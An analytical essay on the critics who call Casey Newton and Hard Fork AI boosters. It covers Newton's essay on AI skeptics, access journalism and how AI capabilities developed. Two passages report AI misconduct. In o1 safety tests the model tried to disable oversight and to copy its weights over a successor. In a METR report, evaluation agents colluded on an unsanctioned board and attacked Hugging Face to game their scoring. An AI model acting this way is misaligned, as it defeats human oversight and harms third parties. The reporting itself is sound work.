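# Critics of Casey Newton and Hard Fork as AI boosters

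## Newton, Hard Fork and the people who criticize them

Casey Newton is a technology journalist in San Francisco who writes the newsletter Platformer. From October 2022 to September 2026, he also hosted Hard Fork, a weekly *New York Times* podcast, with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the paper. They spent most of the show's run discussing artificial intelligence. Several other writers think the two men have served the AI industry better than their audience. The loudest is Ed Zitron, a publicist with a newsletter and a podcast. These critics call Newton and Roose "boosters", meaning people who promote AI companies' claims without testing them. Most of the critics are "skeptics", a loose word for anyone who doubts that present AI is as capable, useful or profitable as its makers say. Skeptics differ considerably over which of these claims they doubt.

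In this dispute, "AI" nearly always means generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that produce text, code, images or sound on request. The chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The dispute is not about other uses of machine learning, such as spam filters. Dave Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, recalls a newspaper essay whose author tried to live without AI for 48 hours and ended up putting his iPhone in a drawer, because Gmail filters spam with machine learning. Karpf points out that giving up only generative AI would have been trivially easy.

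### Newton, Roose and their shows

Newton became known for covering social media companies. According to Wikipedia's article *Casey Newton*, he worked at The Verge, a technology news site, from 2013 to 2020 and wrote a daily newsletter there called The Interface. His best-known reporting was about the workers who screen disturbing posts for Facebook. It was a finalist for the 2020 National Magazine Award and, according to Platformer, helped lead to a $52 million settlement with moderators who had developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Newton founded Platformer in 2020. He says on his website that it has more than 200,000 weekly readers, and he writes in *About Platformer* that its subscribers include executives at Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple.

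Roose started at the *Times* in 2011, covering Wall Street banks, and came back as a technology columnist after some years elsewhere. He says in *Leaving The Times* that he and Newton first pitched a podcast about Web 3.0, meme stocks and the metaverse, not chatbots. Its working title was "Not Gonna Make It", a joke from the crypto boom. The *Times* turned it down. Then the journalist Kara Swisher left her *Times* podcast, which freed a slot for a technology show, and Hard Fork (another crypto term) launched in October 2022.

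Crypto was already collapsing, and one of the first episodes covered the fall of the exchange FTX. In *What was Hard Fork?*, Newton (2026) admits to a lasting fear that if the show had begun a little earlier, FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, would have come on and "beguiled" its hosts. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks into the show's run. In February 2023, Roose published a long and disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which brought him wide attention and some ridicule. From then on, the hosts pursued AI harder than any other story, and their audience grew.

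Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google became regular guests. Roose counts two interviews with Sam Altman of OpenAI, two with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and three with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, in about 200 episodes. That is a small share, but the count leaves out lower-ranking guests from the three companies. Newton responds that he and Roose questioned such guests about safety from the start, and that they also interviewed academics, schoolteachers, students and doctors.

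Newton and Roose left because they wanted to own what they made. Roose had expected to finish in August 2026, but Newton didn't write his farewell until September 17, the day before the last episode. On September 16, NPR (2026) announced their next show, Machine Gods. *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) described it as a "video-first" program about AI. It began in October, runs twice a week, and is due on public radio stations in early 2027. NPR's announcement offers audiences "access to the leaders actively shaping the future of technology", which is roughly what the critics object to. But the guests on the second episode were two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired.

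### Zitron and the other critics

Zitron, a former games journalist, runs EZPR, a public relations firm whose clients have included AI companies. He also writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At. In *thank you*, he reported just over 49,250 subscribers at the end of 2024. *About Where's Your Ed At* now gives 105,000, about half the readership that Newton claims for Platformer. Looking back on five years of Platformer, Newton wrote that its growth had slowed.

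The newsletter also led to Zitron's podcast, Better Offline, after Cool Zone Media read it and recruited him. By October 2025 the show had reached Spotify's top 20 for technology, according to a *Wired* profile quoted in *The growing Ed Zitron media empire* (Roush, 2025). In a *Guardian* interview, *Ed Zitron on big tech, backlash, boom and bust*, Rose (2026) called him a cult figure who was no longer quite an outsider. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu calls him the most widely cited AI skeptic Luu has come across.

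His case is mainly about money. He wrote, in a line quoted by Longreads, "I do not think this is a real industry," and added that it would evaporate without venture capital. Four other writers who have criticized Newton object to different things.

Gary Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University who sold a machine-learning company to Uber in 2016. He shares some of Zitron's doubts about the business, but his main objection is scientific. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he argues that more data and computing power alone will not turn LLMs into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind. He expects AGI to arrive eventually through new ideas, and he thinks LLMs are already dangerous.

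Edward Ongweso Jr., who writes The Tech Bubble, responded to Newton there in "The phony comforts of useful idiots". Molly White, in her own newsletter, describes his subject as the political economy of technology, or how companies finance, develop and use it. That overlaps with Zitron's interest in the industry's finances, but Ongweso's questions would still matter if OpenAI were profitable.

Paris Marx, who writes the newsletter Disconnect and hosts the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, makes the broadest criticism, directed at technology journalism as a whole. In the Disconnect essay *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, Marx argues that reporters are too close to the companies they cover, and that this harmed the public in the case of Uber, which received friendly early coverage. Marx also regards AGI as a science-fiction dream, and so disagrees with both Marcus and Newton.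 In the same essay, Marx praises Newton's work on Facebook's moderators.

Karpf, a professor who writes the newsletter The Future, Now and Then, is the friendliest of the four. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, he calls himself "generally a Casey Newton fan" and Hard Fork a great podcast. But he thinks Newton is too patient with powerful people's predictions. Karpf regards Altman's promise that his product will "solve all of physics" as a fundraising pitch, and he thinks journalists should judge wrong forecasts more strictly the more money and power are behind them. Unlike Zitron's argument, his would hold even if the industry succeeded.

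These critics are only a small sample. Within a week of Newton's December 2024 essay on AI skeptics, Benjamin Riley had sorted the skeptics into at least nine groups (Willison, 2024, *11th December 2024*).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 5, 2024 | Newton publishes his essay on AI skeptics |
| December 6, 2024 | Marcus replies |
| The following days | Ongweso, Marx and Karpf reply; Newton writes a follow-up and holds his ground |
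| October 2025 | *Wired* profiles Zitron; Newton contributes what Longreads calls one of the most vitriolic quotes it has seen in a profile |
| September 8, 2026 | Karpf, still a skeptic, grants that AI coding tools have made significant strides |
| September 16–18, 2026 | NPR announces Machine Gods; Hard Fork ends |
| October 2026 | Machine Gods launches, and its hosts set out their position, which they call "AI realism" |

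### Three claims in one word

"Booster" is a convenient insult because it packs several accusations together. There are at least three, and they need different evidence.

One criticism is that Newton overestimates what AI models can do now or will soon be able to do. Tests and experience can settle this question, and they have increasingly supported him. Karpf does not write code, but he now takes the word of programmers he respects that the tools are useful and "not-at-all fake". He calls this an "interesting, but bounded, phenomenon" and remains unconvinced by the larger promises. AI systems have also begun to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

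Another criticism is that closeness to his sources distorts what he writes. This is usually called access journalism, reporting that depends on interviews and early looks granted by its subjects and may go easier on them to keep that access. The pressure is real. Steven Levy, who wrote a book about Facebook, told the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) that the company afterwards said he had done a fair job and that no one would ever get such access again. Levy added that Mark Zuckerberg can now get his message out through podcasters who will not press him. Newton also has a financial reason to value access. He wrote on Platformer's fifth anniversary that its revenue "correlates fairly closely with scoops". He also discloses in Platformer's *Ethics policy* that his fiancé works at Anthropic. None of this proves that any particular column was softer than it should have been, which could only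 be shown by comparing the columns with the facts.

The third accusation is that he ignores the industry's finances. The important term here is inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, as opposed to training it. In WNYC Studios' *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron*, Zitron explained that a user types a prompt, and the model interprets it and produces a picture or a lot of text. Every answer uses computing power that somebody has to pay for, so a popular product can also be very expensive to run.

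Any of these three claims can be true while the others are false. A reporter might dine with executives every week and still be right about their models, or might know nobody in the industry and be misled by a demonstration. A company might lose money on every customer even though its model writes excellent code, or earn a steady profit from a mediocre one. A critic can show that OpenAI's finances are unsustainable without showing that ChatGPT is useless, and the fact that a programmer finds Claude indispensable does not prove that Anthropic will ever repay its investors.

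Newton has himself blurred the distinction between AI as a technology and AI as a business. In his December 2024 Platformer essay, *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, he defined "real" AI as "a genuine innovation that will likely sustain a large and profitable industry". This combines a claim about technology with a claim about business, and a skeptic could accept the first and reject the second. The definition also makes it hard to say that he ignores money altogether. He cited technology companies' plans to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure in 2025, but he took the spending as a sign that they had seen something real, whereas Zitron treats that kind of figure as a cost.

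### What Newton says he believes

In the 2024 essay, Newton sided with those who think AI is "real and dangerous" against those who, in his view, think it is "fake and sucks". He expected AI to change human life, perhaps radically, with great benefits and great harms. He does not describe himself as a fan of the industry, and he wrote that the chief reason to distrust the companies was that "they might actually succeed in what they are trying to build". Someone can believe AI is powerful without supporting the companies' work, and can want that work to slow down.

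By October 2026 Newton had a new label for his position, "AI realism". Newton and Roose (2026), in *Introducing Machine Gods*, place it between skeptics such as Marcus and Emily Bender and the "accelerationists", who want the government to spread the technology as fast as possible. Their position is favorable to AI but stops short of cheerleading. They concede that AI has yet to deliver the miracles its chief executives promised, intend to take seriously the warnings of people who have quit the AI labs, and themselves use "boosters" for those who promise a utopia. They also love trying new tools, encouraged listeners to build software with AI, and call journalism that cannot ask "what could go right?" hollow and timid.

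Marx sees the warnings as part of the problem. Altman talked up superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) just as politicians began to discuss regulation after ChatGPT's release, and Marx thinks accepting the idea pushes the rules in a direction the industry likes. On this account, Newton can be sincerely alarmed and still help the companies. The argument depends heavily on Marx's belief that superintelligence is a myth. If Newton is right about where the technology is going, the warnings are correct even if Altman finds them useful.

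## The dispute over Newton's essay on AI skeptics

Newton wrote "The phony comforts of AI skepticism" shortly after attending the Curve, a new conference in Berkeley for engineers, independent safety researchers, academics, nonprofit leaders and people who had worked in government. The mood was gloomy, and he couldn't recall anyone there saying that AI development should speed up. He came away struck by an "enormous disconnect" between external critics, who post about AI on social networks and in newsletters, and internal critics, who work on it directly, at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic or as researchers. In Platformer, he put the external critics in his "fake and sucks" camp and the internal ones in the "real and dangerous" camp.

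### Newton's argument

Newton began by arguing that generative AI is real, citing three kinds of evidence. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users. Technology companies planned to spend heavily on infrastructure, and he thought such investors were usually right, even if they had misjudged clean technology and crypto. He gave most weight to a list of ten things AI had done in 2024, including reproducing the lost voice of a patient with ALS and helping persecuted Venezuelan journalists deliver the news through digital avatars. He kept a file of such stories, adding one or two a week, and they had done more than anything else to persuade him that AI would transform human life.

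Newton then summarized the skeptics' case as he understood it. They argue that LLMs only predict and do not understand, that making them bigger has begun to bring smaller gains, and that no one may ever find a way around these limits, so Silicon Valley will probably never earn back its money. He said the argument also implies something skeptics rarely state, which is that superintelligence is unlikely to come soon, if ever, and that LLMs will go the way of NFTs, the digital collectibles that boomed and collapsed. He associated this view with Gary Marcus. He granted that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but thought Marcus's arguments lent academic respectability to people who do.

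Newton replied that the skeptics stare at the floor of AI's abilities while engineers keep raising the ceiling. Marcus had shown that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was terrible at arithmetic, and that GPT-3 proposed absurd solutions to everyday problems. By 2023, GPT-4 answered all of Marcus's prompts correctly. Newton quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who had described a cycle in which a critic finds a simple task that a new model fails, declares that the task requires true intelligence, and moves on to a harder one when the next model succeeds.

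To show that AI is dangerous, Newton first cited Amazon's chief security officer, CJ Moses, who had said that attempted attacks on the company rose from about 100 million to 750 million a day within six or seven months. This is weak evidence about AI because, although Moses was discussing generative AI, the lines Newton quoted don't show how many of the attempts involved it.

The other evidence came from OpenAI's report on o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran the tests. When testers gave o1 signs that it was being watched and would be shut down for pursuing its goal, it tried to disable the oversight in 5% of cases. When it found memos about a new model that would replace it, in 2% of cases it tried to copy out its own weights (the numbers that make up a model) and overwrite its successor. Newton wrote that this was probably no reason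 to panic, since o1 had free rein to be devious. That seems about right, because low rates in an invented scenario show that a model can attempt such things but are weak evidence of how often it would in ordinary use.

### What the critics objected to

Marcus had exchanged emails with Newton on the day of publication and had told him "we will get to AGI". So Marcus had good reason to complain when Newton linked him to the view that superintelligence might never arrive. Newton reported Marcus's real position later in the essay, which makes the earlier attribution harder to excuse. Newton's account of Marcus's views on the AI business was better supported, because Marcus had predicted that generative AI would "soon flame out".

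Marcus also raised a scientific objection, telling Newton that training a model to fix a particular error is different from building one that no longer makes errors of that kind. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had written in 2020 that GPT-3 had trouble with causality and with physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning. Later models got the published examples right, but by then those examples were presumably in the training data, and Marcus said that models often missed slight variations on them. If so, GPT-4's success with his old prompts was weak evidence that it had stopped making those kinds of errors. Neither he nor Newton reported a systematic test with new problems, which would have settled the point.

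Several critics rejected the choice between "fake" and "dangerous". Marcus pointed out that a stupid AI can still produce propaganda, and that one prone to making things up could end up choosing military targets. Karpf developed the point by distinguishing two ways a technology can fail. It may work as intended but have unexpected effects at a larger scale, which was Newton's worry. Or institutions may come to depend on it while its basic flaws remain.

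Karpf's example of the second is ShotSpotter, a system that uses acoustic sensors to locate gunfire for the police. In 2012, *The New York Times* covered privacy questions that assumed the system worked. In 2024, the paper reported on an audit that found the system was wasting New York officers' time. Karpf grants that generative AI works better than ShotSpotter, but its makers also want it to do far more. He thinks the technology is real but the hype is manufactured, so reporters should ask whether a product works before they ask what happens if it works too well.

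In *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, Ongweso (2024) criticized Newton for counting ChatGPT's users without asking why they used it, which employers were introducing such tools, or how the products fitted into OpenAI's business. Ongweso thought this approach favored press releases and product launches over finances, political economy and harm. He also called Newton's treatment of danger vague, which is a little unfair given the figures from Amazon and OpenAI, though those figures concern security and control. Newton did not discuss discrimination in hiring, insurance or housing, which Marcus and Ongweso both raised.

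One host of the technology news site 404 Media's podcast (2024) called Ongweso's rebuttal to Newton the best, and gave the example of faulty software that an employer uses to filter job applicants, which does harm even though it doesn't work. The same host saw nothing terribly wrong with Newton's column as a description of the two ends of a spectrum. The hosts thought the debate had drifted away from what people were doing with generative AI, which, according to their reporting, was mostly filling the internet with spam and ugly pictures.

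Riley, who writes about AI in education, objected to how Newton sorted the skeptics. In Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, he described eight groups and put Marcus alone in a ninth category, because Marcus fits several. Some skeptics are cognitive scientists who doubt that LLMs can reason and form abstractions as people do. Others worry about art or schools. The researchers around Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, regard AI as powerful and object to who holds the power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton like much of AI and think the talk of doom is overdone. For each of the eight groups, Riley asked whether its members believe that AI is fake or that it sucks. He answered "no" for seven and "kind of" for one, the "neo-Luddite wing", where he put Zitron.

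Riley is a skeptic and a friend of Marcus, so he is hardly a neutral judge, and he says the list is only his own impression. But the programmer Simon Willison, whom he listed as a "technical" skeptic, thought the description sounded right. Riley's list also does not fit neatly with Newton's split between external and internal critics. Murray Shanahan, one of the cognitive scientists Riley lists as skeptics, works at Google DeepMind, which makes him an insider by Newton's definition.

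### Checking Newton's evidence

In Disconnect, Marx wrote that many of the stories on Newton's list "do not actually say what he suggests", and that Newton had collected mostly happy ones because he wanted to believe them. Marx saw this as a habit, and noted that Newton had told the crypto investor Chris Dixon in an interview that he regretted having kept an open mind about crypto. Marx did not say which stories these were, but three of the stories on the list make a reasonable test of the charge.

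The first item on the list was that AI had cut customers' losses from scams in half, "according to the Bank of Australia". Newton evidently meant the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CommBank). A week before his essay, Bloomberg's *AI Cuts Scam Losses, Speeds Up Home Loans at Top Australia Bank* (2024) said that, according to the bank, generative AI tools had halved the losses. It added that scams were already falling in Australia. CommBank (2024) was more careful in its own announcement, writing that security features "which use AI" had "aided" the reduction. In its claims about scams and fraud, it linked generative AI only to a separate 30% drop in customer-reported fraud.

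In August of that year, CommBank (2024) had announced what appears to be the same halving without mentioning AI. It credited anti-scam technology, work with other banks and telephone companies, policy measures and better-informed customers. One of its tools, CallerCheck, lets customers verify that a caller is from the bank, which does not seem to require a large language model. Newton repeated Bloomberg's version faithfully, so the exaggeration did not start with him, but the claim was still poor evidence that generative AI is real.

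The bank's later history fits his broader view better. In February 2026, CommBank (2026) said that its AI methods had played "a crucial role" in helping to reduce fraud losses. A month later, Walsh (2026) discussed a report that the bank suspected about A$1 billion of home loans were fraudulent, some involving AI-generated documents.

Newton also wrote, correctly, that AI had pieced together fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh. *Piecing together an ancient epic was slow work. Until AI got involved* (Ofgang, 2024) described a project in Munich that uses machine learning to match photographed pieces of clay tablets. Since 2018 the team had matched more than 1,500 pieces, of which 20 came from Gilgamesh and added detail to over 100 lines. But Newton had told readers that by "AI" he meant generative AI and the LLMs behind it. The Munich team started years before ChatGPT existed, and according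 to its university, LMU, its algorithm recognized a Gilgamesh fragment in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. Nothing in either account suggests that a chatbot or an LLM did the matching.

The tuberculosis item has a similar problem. Newton wrote that AI had detected the disease "by listening to a patient's voice", but the likely source, Google's *This AI model is helping researchers detect disease based on coughs*, describes research on coughs that was still under way. Google trained the audio model, HeAR, on 300 million pieces of audio, including about 100 million cough sounds. An Indian company, Salcit Technologies, was using HeAR to research and improve tuberculosis detection in its product Swaasa. Swaasa is a real product, which NDTV says launched in 2020 and Stanford Social Innovation Review describes as in use at health centers in several Indian states.

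Marx is right about the bank, partly right about tuberculosis and wrong about Gilgamesh. Those three items, out of ten, are too few to show whether "many" of the stories fail. The list has a more serious flaw, which Marcus suspected and a 404 Media host stated outright. Newton promised to discuss only generative AI but then included other kinds of machine learning. Other items belong on the list, such as the podcasts made from PDFs and the chatbots with which hundreds of thousands of people had formed intimate relationships. These items show that generative AI exists and that people use it, which Marcus had never denied.

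The argument from investment has a different weakness. Newton admitted that venture capitalists expect more failures than successes. A few big winners can make up for the losses, so good average returns are little guide to whether any single bet will succeed, even a very large one. As a counterexample, Marcus wrote that week that General Motors' Cruise had put $9 billion into driverless cars and had just shut down its robotaxi operation. Heavy spending shows that well-informed people believe in a technology, which is some evidence in its favor, but it doesn't show that they are right about the profits. When companies copy their rivals' spending, it adds little new evidence.

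### Newton's second column

Newton answered his critics within days, in Platformer's *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*, and mostly kept his position. Karpf wrote that Newton still considered the framing "totally fair". Stiefel, in *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk*, thought he was "basically doubling down". According to Marx, Newton insisted that he knew about AI's drawbacks and pointed to his own reporting on deepfakes.

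Newton also renewed his criticism. A reader of Marcus's newsletter quoted him as complaining that he had found "a genuine lack of curiosity" about whether scaling laws would lead to superintelligence. Scaling laws are the observed tendency of LLMs to improve predictably as developers add data and computing power. The reader objected that they had studied the arguments and been unpersuaded, which is different from lacking curiosity. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus called the charge a lie, since scaling had been perhaps the main question of his newsletter from its first post. He noted that Newton had not apologized for misrepresenting him.

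Newton came closest to a concession on Bluesky, when Riley pressed him to name skeptics other than Marcus. He named only Zitron and Pivot to AI, a publication by Amy Castor and David Gerard. If those were the people he had in mind, they were a fair target but a much smaller group than "external critics". Zitron eventually replied in a March 2025 essay, "The Phony Comforts of AI Optimism".

In early 2025, Max Read, a journalist who covers technology and politics in his newsletter Read Max, described "the backlash to the A.I. backlash." He wrote that it began with Newton's essay, followed by Nate Silver's complaint that the American left was ignoring AI and a column in which Ezra Klein urged doubters to reconsider. Read found it hard to tell whom these writers were answering, because Klein named nobody and Newton named Marcus but then partly took it back. He concluded that they were mainly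 responding to a dismissive mood on social media rather than to the more rigorous critics.

Much of the quarrel came from Newton attributing a real attitude, which annoyed both him and Read, to a professor who did not hold it. Read also thought there was good reason for the changing mood, since chatbots had become more reliable and people with no stake in the industry were finding uses for them. But he rejected talk of AGI, a term so loosely defined that a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly tied it to about $100 billion in profits.

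### What AI has learned to do since

The evidence on AI progress was mixed in December 2024. Marcus noted that Google's new Gemini 2 scored only 35.1 on one benchmark, up from 34.3 for Gemini 1.5, and that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google were both saying the field would need new breakthroughs. He argued that the gains were shrinking, but never claimed that progress had stopped.

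Newton has since won the argument about the ceiling. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its top tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning the problems had become too easy for scores to distinguish the best models.

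Marcus can't explain a model's solution to a previously unsolved problem by saying that the model had seen the answer, as he could with earlier successes. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open question about the limits of quantum computers. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that a proof-checking program had certified the result and that human experts had gone through and understood it.

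Marcus wrote in his first reply that none of the weaknesses he and Davis had listed had been "remotely robustly solved". That claim is no longer tenable for mathematical reasoning. The results provide much less evidence about physical or psychological reasoning, which were on the same list.

Marcus's claim about scaling is harder to judge. He told Newton that if generative AI did improve, the reason would probably be something "beyond more data and compute". Reasoning models such as o1 partly fit that description, because OpenAI also trained them by trial and error to work through problems step by step. Karpf credited Marcus with being right about this at the time. But o1 is still an LLM, and developers also kept adding computing power, so it's unclear what scale alone would have achieved. By 2026, LLMs had improved far more than readers would have expected if they took Marcus to mean that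 the models were close to their limits.

Newton's fear of misbehaving models also looks better founded than it did when he had only o1's test results. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the evaluation group METR (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. The agents attacked a real company, whereas o1's scheming took place in a staged test. The attack doesn't support Newton's complaint that skeptics had a blind spot about danger, since Marcus, Ongweso and Karpf had all warned of harm. Better models also don't make his two camps a fairer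 description of his critics, or show that the industry will be profitable, which was part of his definition of "real".

The best recent support for the skeptics comes from Epoch AI, which also ran FrontierMath. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Marcus's distinction between passing a test and having the general ability still matters, as does Karpf's advice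 to find out whether a product can do a job before relying on it.

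## The charge that Newton is too close to the AI companies

Newton covers companies that choose which reporters to talk to. His critics think he has lost his independence as a result, though they don't all give the same explanation. Access journalism, in the strict sense, means holding back to keep the next interview. But a reporter who has spent years among AI researchers may write the same column because he sincerely came to see the technology as they do. If the column is wrong, it serves readers badly in either case, but only the reporter who held back to keep his access would be dishonest.

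### How access can bend coverage

Steven Levy, who has written about technology for more than four decades, described how reporters get access to tech companies in a 2025 interview with Columbia Journalism Review. In 1984 he could phone Microsoft, say he was coming, and end up in Bill Gates's office with no publicist in the room. Now even the head of a four-person startup may have a PR company that wants to sit in. Levy said Anthropic let him attend meetings and interview Dario Amodei several times because the company thought it was useful and because he has a reputation for telling fair stories.

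"If I get access, I'm going to give them a fair hearing," Levy said. He also talks to critics, and when Microsoft invited him in, he asked for interviews about its anticompetitive behavior. This account includes no threats or killed stories, but the company picks a writer it expects to be fair. Reporters known for harshness are less likely to get in, so the detailed inside accounts come disproportionately from people the companies trust.

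Good behavior doesn't guarantee a journalist continued access either. Five years after his book on Facebook, Levy had not interviewed Mark Zuckerberg again. AI executives can also talk to friendlier hosts than journalists. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous Agents* (2026), Kyle Paoletta reports that OpenAI bought the talk show TBPN in the spring for more than $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has committed billions of dollars to AI startups, produces its own podcast. Because guests can easily go elsewhere, an interviewer risks more by asking a hostile question.

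Repeated contact with insiders influences journalists more slowly. Levy hadn't planned to make Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, a theme of his profile of the company, but he did so because staff kept bringing it up in meetings. He regards this as good reporting, and it probably is, but if he had spent the same days with people who feared losing their jobs to Claude, he would have chosen a different theme. Newton's essay on AI skeptics likewise grew out of a conference where he had met many insiders. In his farewell to Hard Fork, Newton wrote that he and Kevin Roose were "steeped in Silicon Valley founder culture" and that it was "quite contagious". He was explaining why they had started a company, not how they judge AI, but a culture that influenced that decision can presumably also affect what they find plausible.

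Some research has examined the wider pattern. In *The Generative AI Con* (2025), Zitron cites the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, which found that industry sources lead reporting on AI. Rasmus Nielsen of the institute said that coverage often takes claims about what the technology can do "at face value". Zitron also quotes a study that found British coverage encouraged readers to expect technologies "capable of solving nearly any problem".

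These findings make the critics' suspicion reasonable, but they can't show that a particular reporter is compromised. Industry sources can dominate the news without anyone trading favors. For example, a reporter on deadline may repeat a company's claims from a product announcement without meeting any of its executives.

### Zitron's version

Zitron criticized the press in general before he criticized Newton. In an October 2024 passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *tech media ready for the dark enlightenment* (2024), he wrote that Sam Altman could get attention by announcing that superintelligence was "a few thousand days away", because reporters would not ask whether he might be lying. In March 2025, in "The Phony Comforts of AI Optimism", Zitron accused Newton and Roose of "a cynical marketing campaign". He said they were repeating their behavior in the last two hype cycles, when Newton had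 "blindly hyped the metaverse" and Roose had promoted a penguin-themed NFT project.

A month later, Zitron called Newton "a nakedly-captured booster" in *Reality Check* (2025). Much of the essay is about The Information, a technology publication he generally respects, which had reported OpenAI's revenue forecasts without asking how the company would meet them. Zitron argued that objective reporting of such numbers amounts to endorsing them. He also blamed the press for ChatGPT's popularity, saying that nearly every outlet had written about AI for two years and named ChatGPT each time. Without this "free media campaign", he thought, the product would have faded.

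His best example concerns user numbers. OpenAI said on March 31, 2025, that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. Two weeks later Altman said that about 10% of the world "uses our systems a lot", and according to Zitron, the media took this to mean 800 million weekly users. Zitron concluded that Altman had lied. Altman may instead have been speaking loosely, or counting more than weekly ChatGPT users, but in either case reporters had even less reason to turn his remark into a statistic.

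The rest of the argument is weaker. A company's forecast is news to anyone thinking of investing in it, and a reporter can attribute it to the company without believing it. Such a story goes wrong when it omits what would have to happen for the forecast to come true. Zitron also undercuts his own explanation of ChatGPT's success by saying that ChatGPT understands requests better than Google Search does, which is a good reason to keep using it and has nothing to do with the press.

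The word "cynical" is the hardest part of the charge to defend, since it implies that Newton doesn't believe what he writes. Zitron's examples, if they hold up, would show only that Newton is too easily impressed.

### What the coverage contained

The metaverse example is weak. Platformer's *Why people are mad at the metaverse* has the subtitle "It's too hyped, too hard, and too much. What if it happens anyway?", which a writer blindly promoting the idea probably wouldn't have chosen. The second half of the subtitle does resemble Newton's later approach to AI, which is to take seriously the possibility that a company will succeed and ask what would follow. The charge about NFTs concerns only Roose.

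Zitron's most detailed attack is on Newton's February 2025 review of OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that browses the web and writes a report with citations. In Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent*, Newton said he asked it how publishers could benefit from the "Fediverse", a group of social networks that can exchange posts. The tool asked him four clarifying questions and produced 4,955 words in five minutes. Newton found the report much deeper than one of about 2,000 words from Google's similar product, and wrote that consultants, academics and journalists could already find the tool valuable.

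Newton published the whole report, so Zitron could check it. He found that it repeatedly cited one article from the trade publication Digiday, along with marketing copy from a company called Twipe and posts from the forums Hacker News and Reddit. It also copied one phrase from Digiday. These are serious faults in a research tool, but Newton's review praised the report's depth and detail without mentioning them or assessing its sources.

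But the review also criticized the tool. In a second test, Newton asked Deep Research to explain itself, and its answer got the release order wrong, placing OpenAI's version before Google's. He told readers that such a basic error should make them wonder what else was wrong. He said the tool worked best for people who already knew their subject, and he quoted a history professor who called ChatGPT "a disaster" for student cheating. Zitron mocked the advice about prior knowledge and called the praise "fawning", but he left out the error Newton had caught.

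Other reviewers also liked the tool. Charter, a publication about work, listed Newton's verdict beside that of the economist Tyler Cowen, who compared the tool's output to that of "a good PhD-level research assistant". Willison (2025) called it the best version of the idea he had tried, but warned that readers can't easily detect what such a report omits. The skeptical reviewers looked harder at the sources. In *The Deep Research problem*, Evans checked a sample report from OpenAI's product page and found that its figures on smartphone adoption came partly from Statcounter, which measures web traffic. Newton's enthusiasm was therefore fairly ordinary, and his mistake looks like haste, since he wrote within about a day of the tool's announcement.

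The infographic is a better example for the critics. Zitron was almost certainly referring to a Platformer article headlined "People are using AI to learn more", which presented "exclusive data from Anthropic" about how people use Claude. Anthropic (2025) published its own report on the data on March 27, so Platformer seems to have had little more than early access. The headline also applies a company's finding about users of its own chatbot to people in general.

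Outsiders can't check such data. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* (2026), the researcher Anka Reuel says there is "no independent source to corroborate it", and other researchers complain that AI companies release only what they want the public to see. Anthropic's figures may still be accurate, but access clearly affected coverage in this case, because Anthropic chose the subject, supplied the evidence and gave Newton a reason to publish quickly.

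Roose wrote a column on AI welfare, the idea that AI systems might one day have experiences that matter morally. He interviewed Kyle Fish, whom Anthropic had hired to study the question. Christopher Mims, a technology columnist at *The Wall Street Journal*, responded that such stories are "a form of uncritical advertising for AI companies", according to Axios' *Coming up* (2025). The Brookings Institution's *Do AI systems have moral status* describes the interview as sympathetic and credits Roose with giving Anthropic's program a significant boost.

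The column did include a warning, in a passage reproduced on Slashdot, so "uncritical" is too strong. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Roose that chatbots are such good mimics that a convincing speech about feelings doesn't show that they have any. Ingram, in *What should we do if an AI becomes conscious?*, thought the mockery on social media was overdone, though he enjoyed some of it. Still, Kaplan works for the company promoting the idea, and a columnist needs to look elsewhere for stronger doubts. Mims's complaint is a fair criticism of Roose, but it has little to do with Newton.

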